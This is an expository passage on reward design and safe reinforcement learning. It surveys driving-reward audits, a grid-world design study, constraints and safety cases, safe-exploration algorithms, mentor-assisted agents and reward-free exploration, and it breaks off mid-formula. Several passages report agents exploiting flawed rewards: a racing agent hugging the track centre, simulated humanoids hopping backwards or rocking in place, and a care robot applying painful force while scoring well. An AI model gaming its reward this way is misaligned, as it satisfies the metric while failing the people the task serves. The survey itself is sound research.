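How serious this restriction is depends on what counts as the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that it applies to rewards defined on the same state space that makes the transitions Markov. If the robot's state also includes the side it used at the first junction, the designers can give a reward of 1 if it takes the same side at the second and 0 otherwise. The difficulty is then foreseeing that the robot needs this memory.

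In experiments on randomly generated problems, mostly with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues found that some sets of acceptable policies could not be expressed by any reward function under nearly all the conditions they tried. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function, or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. But the algorithm requires the transition probabilities as input, which the agent is supposed to be learning.

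### Evaluating the function at unvisited states

An agent can use a formula to compute the reward for a new state only if it can supply every quantity in the formula. This is easy for the hovering drone. But in an earlier version of their article, Knox and colleagues tried to write three terms of a driving reward and found each harder than it looked.

One term was progress towards the destination. The obvious formula rewards the share of the route completed, but it gives the same expected reward to a taxi that always stops halfway as to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before departure. Passengers would prefer the second taxi. A better formula would need to account for how useful each drop-off point is to the passenger, which depends on whether she is going to the chemist for urgent medicine or a snack. The taxi is unlikely to have that information.

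To reward obeying the law, the designers would need to encode traffic rules and penalties for every region and set an exchange rate between fines and time in court. The third term, passenger experience, includes a passenger's fright when the car brakes later than she expected, even if it was never in danger. No sensor measures that fright directly, and a survey after every journey would be a nuisance. If the designers do use ratings, the agent has a different kind of access to the reward, because it learns a passenger's rating only after the journey.

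Simulation can hide this difficulty, because a simulator can report quantities that a real robot or observer can't see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a simulated care robot that scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to judge from video. Two of the paper's authors watched recordings and rated whether the robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on table-top manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks.

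A version of this problem also arises when an agent plans with a learned model. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) notes that a flawed model may generate states for which the reward function is undefined. For example, a traffic model might predict two cars occupying the same space. The reward formula may still return a number for that state, but the designers never considered what that number should be, and the agent's plan may depend on it.

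### Whether the function ranks outcomes as intended

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They chose ten arbitrarily for close study and reconstructed the reward functions with help from the original researchers. They then applied the eight sanity checks in the table below. Failing any of the first five indicates a flaw in the reward function, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

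| Check | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping: payments for a style of driving instead of an outcome | Shaping in 13 of 19; none of the 8 studied closely gave a guarantee that it was safe |
| Preference order: a worse journey scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance: the function accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes that an agent can learn to exploit | No catastrophic case; one racing agent kept to the centre of the track because the reward favoured it |
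| Missing attributes, such as passenger comfort | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes that count the same outcome twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description of the problem in the paper | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues checked the preference order by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions they could evaluate gave the crash a higher return. The two-road reward fails in the same way, giving 5 to a fast journey that crashes after five steps and 0 to a car that never leaves the garage.

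The risk check asks how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. Suppose the designers of the two-road reward add a penalty $C$ for a crash. A successful fast journey returns 10, a crash at the halfway point returns $5-C$, and staying parked returns 0. If a proportion $p$ of journeys succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

$$10p+(1-p)(5-C)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{C-5}{10}.$$

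This is the number of successful journeys for each crash. Adding the half journey before the crash gives a total distance of $C/10$ journeys per crash. If the designers want the car to stay parked unless it can drive the length of 100,000 journeys per crash, they have to set $C$ to 1,000,000.

Knox and colleagues converted each of the nine published functions into kilometres per crash in this way and compared the results with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest function, a car that crashed up to 2,000 times as often as legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

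These reward functions come from research papers, not from cars on public roads, and one was written for a racing game. The calculations also leave out discounting, though nearly all the researchers used it in training. A company preparing a car for certification might well write a better reward function. Still, the researchers were specialists publishing in selective venues, and finding the mistake in the preference order takes only a few minutes of arithmetic.

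A defender could reply that the penalty is mild on purpose. If the penalty for crashing is too large, an agent that still drives badly will learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that the right penalty depends on how well the agent currently drives, so it belongs to the training method. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

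The true value also causes a numerical problem on the usual reward scale of 0 to 1. With $C$ at 1,000,000, a full journey on the fast road is worth about 0.00001 more than staying parked, so a car that never moves would satisfy a guarantee that the agent is within 0.001 of the best policy.

Booth and colleagues looked for ranking errors in a setting simple enough to check every answer. They gave 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in the grid world mentioned above. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only if it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have specified the task exactly,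 and the available algorithms could learn from it.

Almost all participants (97 per cent) chose something more elaborate, and 53 per cent submitted functions whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. One of these functions assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. Its best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look like a sensible ranking of the four conditions.

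A rough calculation for a layout with food and water nine steps apart shows why. After reaching the food, the agent can eat for about ten steps, earning a reward of 1 per step, before it gets thirsty. It then receives −1 per step on the nine-step walk to the water and 0.3 per step on the walk back. Its total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while an agent that stays at the water gets 0.3 per step. The participant had ranked conditions by how good they seemed at a single moment, as 83 per cent of the group did at some point. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

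When food and water were in adjacent corners of the grid, 83 per cent of the submitted functions were valid, compared with 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe this as a designer's usual situation. She makes sure that the reward works in the training scenarios she has in mind, but can't vouch for it in others. They propose that agents treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants.

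The study is limited. It covers one artificial task, most of the participants were students, and they had only an hour, which is less time than a safety engineer would get. But the task also had an exact score and only four numbers to choose, and real tasks rarely have either.

Benchmark designers, who have more time, also make mistakes of this kind. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. The two raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that odd training runs weren't the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards.

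### Whether only the world remains uncertain

The argument separates the objective, which the designers supply, from the world, which the agent learns about. Abel and colleagues cast doubt on this separation. They prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments with the same states and actions, even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. They conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. Designers who share the agent's uncertainty about how the world responds may therefore be unable to write a reward function that ranks behaviour correctly in every world they consider possible.

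Sometimes one unknown parameter affects both how a system moves and how much reward it receives on average. *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based MPC with Partially-Unknown Cost Function* (2021) studies this case in model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The weight of a lorry's load, for instance, affects both the lorry's braking distance and its fuel cost. The engineer can write the formula for fuel cost without knowing the weight, but the agent can't calculate the cost until it has learned the weight.

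Even a reward function that ranks everything correctly when deployed may later stop doing so. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper, observes that reward design assumes the states and actions keep their meaning over time and match how the activity really works. If a city gives a traffic lane to cyclists, driving in that lane takes on a different meaning, but a reward function written before the change will still score it the same way.

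### Ways to repair the argument

One reply is to separate constraints from the reward, which mainly repairs the ranking premise. At the break-even crash risk in the two-road example, $q=0.0507$, a journey on the fast road has a 41 per cent chance of ending in a crash. Few designers who chose rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0 would have intended to accept that risk. A constraint lets them state the acceptable risk directly. If they allow at most a 1 per cent chance of a crash per journey, the agent may take the fast road only when $q$ is below about 0.001.

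The agent now has more to learn, because it needs about 3,000 steps without a crash to be 95 per cent confident that $q$ is that low. Some of the work that Plaut and colleagues describe avoids this by assuming that the agent knows which actions are unsafe. This is a much stronger assumption than that the agent knows Crash is a forbidden state, because knowing which actions are unsafe includes knowledge of how the world responds to them.

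Constraints also help with objectives that no single reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that designers can characterise any set of acceptable deterministic policies with several reward functions at once. For the delivery robot, let the cost be 1 for going left at the first junction and −1 for going left at the second, and require the total to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Both consistent policies give 0, and both inconsistent ones fall outside the range. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a robot that tosses a coin at each junction also has an expected total of 0 but is inconsistent half the time.

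Another reply is to specify only the catastrophic outcomes. This makes the writing and ranking premises easier to meet, because people who disagree about comfort and speed will still agree that a parked car is better than a crashed one. It also helps with evaluation, because a car can detect a collision more easily than a passenger's unease. But the specification no longer describes the car's job. As Plaut and colleagues remark, a vehicle that stays safe by never moving is hardly a vehicle. The designers must also specify that it should drive, which again requires them to trade progress against risk.

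Regulators' measures show how much a short list of bad events leaves out. California requires companies to report each collision and how far their cars travel per disengagement, which is when the automated mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that a driving reward should include, and each of these measures covers two of them, distance and the number of bad events. A cautious safety driver who takes over early reduces collisions but also shortens the distance per disengagement, which makes the car look worse on that measure.

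The remaining reply is to have other people examine the reward function before deployment, as part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outline one for a system that continues to learn. Its top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, is supported by claims that the current configuration is safe, that the system can change its behaviour safely in response to rewards, and that it can otherwise move to a fail-safe state. They list the choice of reward and cost among the open challenges. An overly protective choice would remove much of the benefit of using reinforcement learning, and an overly liberal one would increase the risk.

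Such a review would support the ranking premise with evidence, and researchers have produced several tools for it. The checks by Knox and colleagues need little more than arithmetic. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of behaviour agrees with a stakeholder's, and warns that the result may mislead if the stakeholder's stated preferences don't reflect their beliefs. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for test environments that would expose a flawed reward. In one of these, the automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A reviewer who tested only difficult-looking scenarios would probably have left this one out.

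A safety case must also state the environment it applies to, which partly answers the objection that designers can't write a reward for an unknown world. Bragg and Habli point out that engineers must revisit the safety argument when predictions about that environment stop being true. They also ask whose values the system should embody, since the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. In the two-road example, reviewers would quickly notice that the reward has no penalty for a crash, but passengers and pedestrians might still want different values of $C$.

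## What a known reward does for an agent that cannot undo its errors

Even when reviewers have approved a reward function and the agent can evaluate it everywhere, the agent still has to learn how the world responds to its actions. If some errors are permanent, the agent may make one before it has learned enough to avoid it.

### Optimism about unvisited states

An optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2 assigns the highest possible reward to a state it has never visited. An agent that uses it on the two roads, and has sampled the payments of 0.8 and 1 but has never crashed, therefore expects 1 per step in Crash. Because it expects the same payment whether it crashes or not, it values the fast road at 10 for any $q$, and would drive fast even if it knew $q$ exactly.

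An agent that knows the reward function gives Crash its true value of 0, so evidence about $q$ can change its decision. Suppose both agents receive a record of 1,000 steps on the fast road that shows 100 crashes but no rewards. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95 per cent confidence interval for $q$ runs from 0.057 to 0.143. Even at 0.057, the most favourable value in that interval, the fast road is worth 7.79, so the agent that knows the reward function takes the slow road. The agent that samples its rewards still values the fast road at 10.

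Without such a record, knowing the reward helps much less. The agent is now optimistic about $q$ instead, so it starts by assuming that $q$ is 0 and again values the fast road at 10. If $q$ is really 0.1, the interval excludes the break-even value of 0.0507 only after about 760 fast steps. If the agent gets a fresh start after every journey, this takes about 117 journeys, 76 of which end in a crash, and its regret is about 174. If the agent can never leave Crash, it crashes after ten steps on average and can't use what it has then learned, that $q$ isn't 0.

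A pessimistic agent would assume the worst about $q$ and take the slow road from the start. If $q$ is really 0.01, it loses 1.56 per journey and never finds out. But it doesn't crash, because it already knows that the slow road is safe.

### Heaven or Hell

Pessimism fails when the agent has no safe alternative. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). The agent gets one choice between two actions it has never tried, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

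Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and the agent knows both numbers. There are two possible worlds. Action 1 leads to Heaven in the first and to Hell in the second, and action 2 does the opposite. If the agent chooses action 1 with probability $p$, its expected loss over $T$ steps is $(1-p)(T-1)$ in the first world and $p(T-1)$ in the second. These add up to $T-1$, so the expected loss is at least $(T-1)/2$ in one of the worlds. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$ whatever algorithm it uses. Knowing the reward function doesn't help, because the function is the same in both worlds.

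Now suppose the agent knows that action 1 leads to a green room and action 2 to a red one, but not which room gives a reward of 1. By the same calculation, it loses at least $(T-1)/2$ in one of the two cases. To choose correctly in this problem, the agent has to know both which room gives the reward and which action leads there, and knowing only one of these doesn't help.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a more general result. An agent that is certain to become optimal eventually, whatever its environment, must at some point try every finite sequence of actions, including any that destroy it.

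Theorists avoid the problem by adding assumptions, which Plaut and colleagues sort into three groups. The first ensures that the agent can recover from every error, for example through resets or a finite diameter. The second gives the agent prior knowledge that keeps it out of traps, and the third lets it ask someone for help.

### Known transitions and unknown dangers

A rover on Mars may know how it moves but not which places are dangerous. In *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng and Ratliff (2020) study such an agent, which knows the transition probabilities but has to learn the reward and one or more costs from noisy samples. Throughout learning, it may follow only policies whose long-run average costs are within fixed limits.

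Their algorithm, C-UCRL, is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It puts a confidence interval around each reward and cost estimate and plans with the upper end. If the agent has never tried an action in some state, C-UCRL gives that action a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the highest possible values. The action looks attractive, but its assumed cost would usually put the agent over its cost limit.

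The safety proof relies on every true cost lying below the top of its interval, which happens with high probability. Because the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate how often a policy will visit each state and use this to compute an upper bound on the policy's average cost. If that bound is within the limit, so is the true average cost. If the transitions were unknown, the visit frequencies would be uncertain too, and Zheng and Ratliff leave that case to future work.

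Pessimism alone would stop the agent from ever learning that an untried action is harmless, so the agent needs a baseline policy that already meets the limits and occasionally tries every action in every state. In round $k$ the agent follows the baseline for $h$ steps, updates its estimates and then follows its own best policy for $(k-1)h$ steps. After $T$ steps, it has spent on the order of $\sqrt T$ steps on the baseline. The proof counts only the visits made during these steps, so the errors in the estimates are of order $T^{-1/4}$. Over $T$ steps they add up to regret of order $T^{3/4}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for a learner without cost limits. At a million steps, these are about 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

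In one experiment, the agent chooses between two arms, and the arm with the higher reward has a cost above the limit. The best policy pulls that arm 75 per cent of the time. The agent started from a baseline that pulled each arm equally often, and the higher-reward arm's average share of pulls never rose above 75 per cent.

A limit on average cost suits something like wear on the rover's wheels, but not traps. The assumption that the baseline policy keeps returning to every state rules traps out, because the policy must then be able to leave every state. The limit also permits any disaster that is rare enough and temporary.

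Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the agent to visit only safe states, which are those where a safety function $g$ is at or above a threshold. The reward and $g$ are unknown, and transitions are deterministic. The agent must start in a set of states it knows to be safe, or it couldn't take a first step. The safety function must also change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, or the agent could infer nothing about a state before entering it.

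Suppose the threshold is 0, $L$ is 0.2 per metre, and the agent is confident that $g$ is at least 0.6 at its present position. Every position within 3 metres is then safe. Before the agent moves to one, it also checks that it can return to previously certified states along a certified route. Otherwise a rover could drive into a crater with a level floor and sides too steep to climb. The certified region grows as the agent moves and measures $g$, and the agent then looks for the best policy within it. Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe and finds a near-optimal policy.

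This agent can avoid dangerous states it has never visited, without knowing the safety function. It relies on the function being smooth, so the approach fails where danger begins abruptly. If $g$ records only whether the rover has fallen off a cliff, its value a centimetre from the edge is the same as anywhere else on the plateau. The designers need a quantity that gives some warning, such as the slope of the ground, and a large enough value of $L$. If they double $L$ to be careful, they halve the distance over which the agent can certify states as safe. They therefore have to know something about the safety function in advance, even though the agent doesn't know its values.

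### Known costs and unknown dynamics

Designers can often describe the dangerous states without knowing what leads to them. In an example from Wachi and Sui, a drone's engineers know that a tilt of more than 50 degrees is unsafe, but they don't know the drone's exact parameters. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. The agent must learn the dynamics while keeping the expected discounted cost of every episode within a budget $d$. It starts with a cautious policy, built from a simulator or old data, that stays within the budget under every model of the dynamics the agent considers possible.

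Before each action, the SOOPER algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to the predicted cost of taking the action and following the cautious policy from then on. If the sum is below the budget $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. For example, if $d = 1$ and the cost so far is 0.3, the agent takes an action with a predicted cost of 0.6 but not one with a predicted cost of 0.8.

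The safety proof requires the predicted cost to be at least as high as the true cost. The agent's model of the dynamics has an error band, and SOOPER adds a penalty to each predicted step in proportion to the band's width. Since the agent knows the cost function, the dynamics are the only source of error, and Wendl and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty offsets this error with high probability. The rest of the proof is an induction over steps. The cautious policy is within the budget at the start. Before each later action, the agent checks that it could still switch to the cautious policy afterwards and remain within the budget, so it can always switch in time.

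The agent looks for better policies in simulation, where a crash does no harm. A simulated episode ends when the agent would have to switch to the cautious policy in reality, and the agent then receives a deliberately low estimate of what that policy would go on to earn. This encourages the agent to look for routes that don't trigger the switch. It also receives a bonus for going where the model is uncertain. As it collects data there, the error band narrows, and it can use policies it previously had to reject. Wendl and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

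In the theorems, only the dynamics are unknown, but the practical version of SOOPER also learns the reward and the cost. The safety argument can in principle be extended to a learned cost. If every cost estimate is within $e$ of the truth, the predicted total is off by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, as with reward errors, and adding $e$ to the estimated cost of every step covers that error. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step uses up 1 unit of the budget, so the agent would switch to the cautious policy very early until it had learned the cost well. It would also have to estimate the cost of states that it avoids, which again requires a smoothness assumption.

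Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled racing car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the agent earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy on average and stayed within the cost limit. But somebody can return this car to the start after it hits a tyre. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets among the open problems, along with limits on the probability of entering particular states.

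The cautious policy also limits what the agent can achieve. The regret proof assumes that, from any state, this policy incurs no more cost than the best one. If that assumption fails, the agent may converge only to the best policy among those that always let it switch back to the cautious policy within the budget.

### Asking a mentor

The agents discussed so far were given a safe place to start or a safe policy to follow. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that has neither. It runs for $T$ steps without a reset, in an MDP that may contain traps and infinitely many states. At any step it may query a mentor, who shows the action they would take there. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately for $T$ steps from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is $T-1$. The aim is to make both regret and the number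 of queries grow more slowly than $T$.

The agent saves queries by using the mentor's earlier answers in similar states. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption behind this local generalisation. Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$. If the agent is in $s$ but copies what the mentor did in $s'$, the probabilities of the next states change by at most $L$ times the distance between the two:

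$$\|P(s,\pi^m(s))-P(s,\pi^m(s'))\|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the two spots must be far apart in the numbers that describe the state. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it needs to measure how far it is from the relevant earlier states.

At each step, an algorithm predicts the mentor's action. The agent then looks for an earlier query, made within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its current state, in which the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it takes the action; otherwise it queries the mentor, takes the action the mentor shows and stores the answer. It also occasionally queries at random to improve the predictions. A wrong prediction raises the probability of a disaster by at most $L\varepsilon$, because the mentor took the same action in a nearby state.

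To turn this into a bound on regret, let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the agent's state and action at step $t$, and let $s^m_t$ be the state that the mentor would have reached. Adding and subtracting the reward for the mentor's action in the agent's state splits the regret in two:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\big]}_{\text{state-based regret}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{action-based regret}}.$$

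The state-based part of regret is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would be in, and the action-based part is the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the same state. The mentor could do no better than an agent in Crash, so that agent has no action-based regret and its whole loss is state-based. Liu and Su's definition of regret starts from the agent's current state, so it excludes this state-based loss.

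With $n$ numbers describing each state, Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and allow about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ random queries. The prediction algorithm then makes about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ wrong guesses, each of which adds a risk of about $\varepsilon$, and a disaster costs at most $T$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss is

$$\underbrace{T^{1/(2n+2)}}_{\text{wrong guesses}}\times\underbrace{T^{-2/(2n+2)}}_{\text{risk from each}}\times\underbrace{T}_{\text{cost of a disaster}}=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

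The total number of queries is of the same order. For $n=1$ and a million steps, the agent makes about 32,000 queries and 32 wrong guesses. Each wrong guess adds a risk of about 0.001, so the total added risk is about 3 per cent.

### How slowly the mentor becomes unnecessary

Dividing the regret by $T$ gives the loss per step, $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which is also the share of steps on which the agent makes a query. Both fall very slowly as $T$ grows when $n$ is large.

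| Numbers describing the state ($n$) | Loss and queries per step at $T=10^6$ | Steps needed to bring this down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 0.10 | $10^6$ |
| 5 | 0.32 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 0.53 | $10^{22}$ |

The state of a robot arm with five joints includes at least ten numbers, the angle and speed of each joint. By this count, its mentor would still be answering about half the time after a million steps.

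The full regret bound is worse, because it also contains $L$ and a factor $d\log T$, where $d$ measures how many different policies the mentor might be following. Even if $L$ and $d$ are both 1, this factor multiplies the bound on regret per step by about 14 at a million steps. For $n\ge 2$ the bound is then above 1, so it guarantees nothing, because no agent can lose more than 1 per step.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They attribute the slow rate to the number of queries needed to cover an $n$-dimensional space, and suggest that examples collected beforehand could reduce that number. The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built such a detector.

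### Where the knowledge of what is good comes from

This agent never observes a reward. Plaut and colleagues note that agents in MDPs normally do, but their algorithm doesn't use rewards. The agent's behaviour depends only on the states and the mentor's answers, so it would behave the same under any reward function. Heaven or Hell showed that knowing the reward doesn't guarantee safety, and this theorem shows that an agent can be safe without knowing it.

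The mentor supplies the knowledge instead. Suppose the agent on the two roads makes one query at the start, and the mentor, who knows that $q$ is 0.1 and that crashing is bad, takes the slow road. The agent can now act correctly without learning $q$ or any of the rewards. If the mentor takes the fast road, the agent follows, crashes as often as the mentor does, and has no regret by this definition. The theorem guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor, even if the mentor is incompetent.

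A known reward would let the agent notice that the mentor performs badly. But to do better, the agent would have to try an action the mentor has never shown it, and that action could lead to Hell.

Kosoy (2019), as summarised by Plaut and colleagues, gives conditions under which a delegative reinforcement learning agent can safely do better than its mentor. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then safely try anything the mentor might do, including the best action, and its average regret against the optimal policy falls to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

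But Kosoy needs stronger assumptions about the world. One is that there are finitely many states, so an agent with enough time can query the mentor in all of them. The regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. The agent must also compute the probability of each hypothesis about its environment given everything it has observed, and Kosoy assumes finitely many hypotheses to make this feasible.

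### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen drop the Markov assumption, so the next observation may depend on the whole history. Their agent does observe rewards. It assigns probabilities to the environments in a countable set that includes the true one, and normally follows the plan with the highest expected reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers let the agent believe they could be as low as $-L$, where $L$ is now a large number that the designers choose. After a long run of high rewards, the agent considers a large loss unlikely as long as it continues as before, but it has no such evidence about anything new.

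As a simplified example, suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step on the slow road. It thinks the fast road will yield 1 per step forever with probability $1-p$ and the lowest possible reward forever with probability $p$. If it knows that the lowest reward is 0, the fast road is worth $1-p$ per step, and the agent takes it when $p$ is below 20 per cent. If it believes that the lowest reward could be $-100$, the fast road is worth $1-101p$, and the agent takes it only when $p$ is below about 0.2 per cent. The designers have made the agent more cautious by not telling it that the reward never falls below 0.

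A mentor chooses the next action if even the best plan has an expected value of $-1$ or less. Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from strategies it wouldn't have tried. At step $t$ this happens with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the mentor then stays in control for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. The mentors' share of the time slowly goes to zero. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a million steps, the agent acts for about 100 steps between random takeovers, each lasting about 230 steps, so the mentors are in control about 70 per cent of the time. By $10^{12}$ steps their share is about 4 per cent.

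Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than the best mentor's grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. A larger $L$ makes the agent more cautious but weakens the bound behind this result. The bound includes the term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$, and the total being bounded can't exceed $T$. At $L=100$, that term alone is larger than $T$ until about $2\times10^{14}$ steps, so the bound is uninformative until then.

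The comparison also starts from whatever situation the agent has reached. An agent already in a trap can satisfy it, since the mentors could do no better from there. The three guarantees on reward therefore differ in both their assumptions and what they compare the agent with.

| | Environment | What the mentor must do | Guarantee on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | MDP with possibly infinitely many states, and traps | Follow a policy from a known class and act in ways that carry over to similar states | Regret of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ against the mentor, up to logarithms |
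| Kosoy | MDP with finitely many states, and traps | Take only safe actions, and sometimes the best one | Average regret against the optimal policy goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1 |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Any environment in a countable set of models | Avoid whatever the agent should avoid | Noticeably worse than the best mentor, from the agent's current situation, at little more than $T^{2/3}$ steps |

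Ebtekar and Cohen rely on a separate safety theorem to protect against traps. It covers events that a short computer program can recognise from the history. The agent's own planning never causes such an event before a mentor has caused it. If a crash is simple enough to recognise in this way and no mentor ever crashes, the agent's planning won't lead to a crash either. The mentors only have to know a safe action in each situation, whereas a supervisor who blocks the agent's mistakes would have to recognise every dangerous action. But once a mentor has crashed, the theorem no longer rules out a crash by the agent.

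## Rewards that are revealed late, in total or not at all

Designers usually revise a reward function several times, and data that an agent collected while pursuing one version may be of little use for the next. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the task into two phases. In the first, the agent explores the environment and records states and actions, but receives no reward. In the second, it receives a reward function and must compute a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, using only those records. The guarantee has to hold for every reward function at once, including one chosen to exploit the weakest points in the data.

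In the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, the agent takes each state and step in turn, gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it, and estimates the transition probabilities from the transitions it observes. It can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, because they add little to any policy's value. In the example of the two roads, this agent would train itself to crash, which is harmless in a simulator but rules the method out for a real car.

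### Why serving every reward costs more

Suppose the agent tries one action $n$ times in a state from which it can move to any of $S$ states, and estimates the transition probabilities from the results. If the reward function is fixed in advance, the best values $V(s')$ of the next states are $S$ fixed numbers, and the agent needs only their average, $\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')$. When those values lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of the estimated average is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$ however many states there are, because the errors in the individual probabilities largely cancel.

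A reward function that arrives later may happen to give 1 to exactly those states whose probability the agent has overestimated and 0 to the rest. Nothing cancels then, and the error in the average is

$$\frac12\sum_{s'}\left|\hat P(s')-P(s')\right|,$$

which is the total variation distance between the estimated and the true distribution. If all next states are equally likely, this comes to about $0.4\sqrt{S/n}$. With 1,000 states and 10,000 samples, the error is about 0.005 for the reward function fixed in advance and 0.13 for the least favourable one. To bring the second figure down to the first, the agent would need about 640 times as many samples, a number that grows in proportion to $S$.

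Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of episodes an agent needs when it explores without knowing the reward function. Their construction begins with a single state whose actions lead to many final states with nearly equal probability. To plan well for exponentially many reward functions, the agent must learn the whole distribution for each action, which takes on the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The factor $S$ comes from learning the transitions into $S$ states, whereas in most earlier lower bounds it comes from learning the transitions out of them. Placing copies of this problem at the ends of a branching tree multiplies the bound by the usual factor of $S$ as well, and a chain of rewards in the final states multiplies it by $H^2$. The resulting bound is of order $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ when the agent has the reward function from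 the start.

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) raises the lower bound to order $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ for problems whose transition probabilities may differ from step to step. In its construction, the agent can wait at the start, and each reward function makes it leave at one particular step. The agent therefore has to learn a separate set of probabilities for each of about $H$ steps. Existing algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors.

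A long horizon adds little difficulty if the transition probabilities are the same at every step and the total reward in an episode is at most 1. For that case, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) prove in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* that $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

### A short list of candidate rewards

The delay alone doesn't cause the extra factor of $S$. Suppose the designers have narrowed their choice to $M$ reward functions. For one state and action, the agent then has $M$ averages to estimate, and by Hoeffding's inequality it needs

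$$n=\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2e^2}$$

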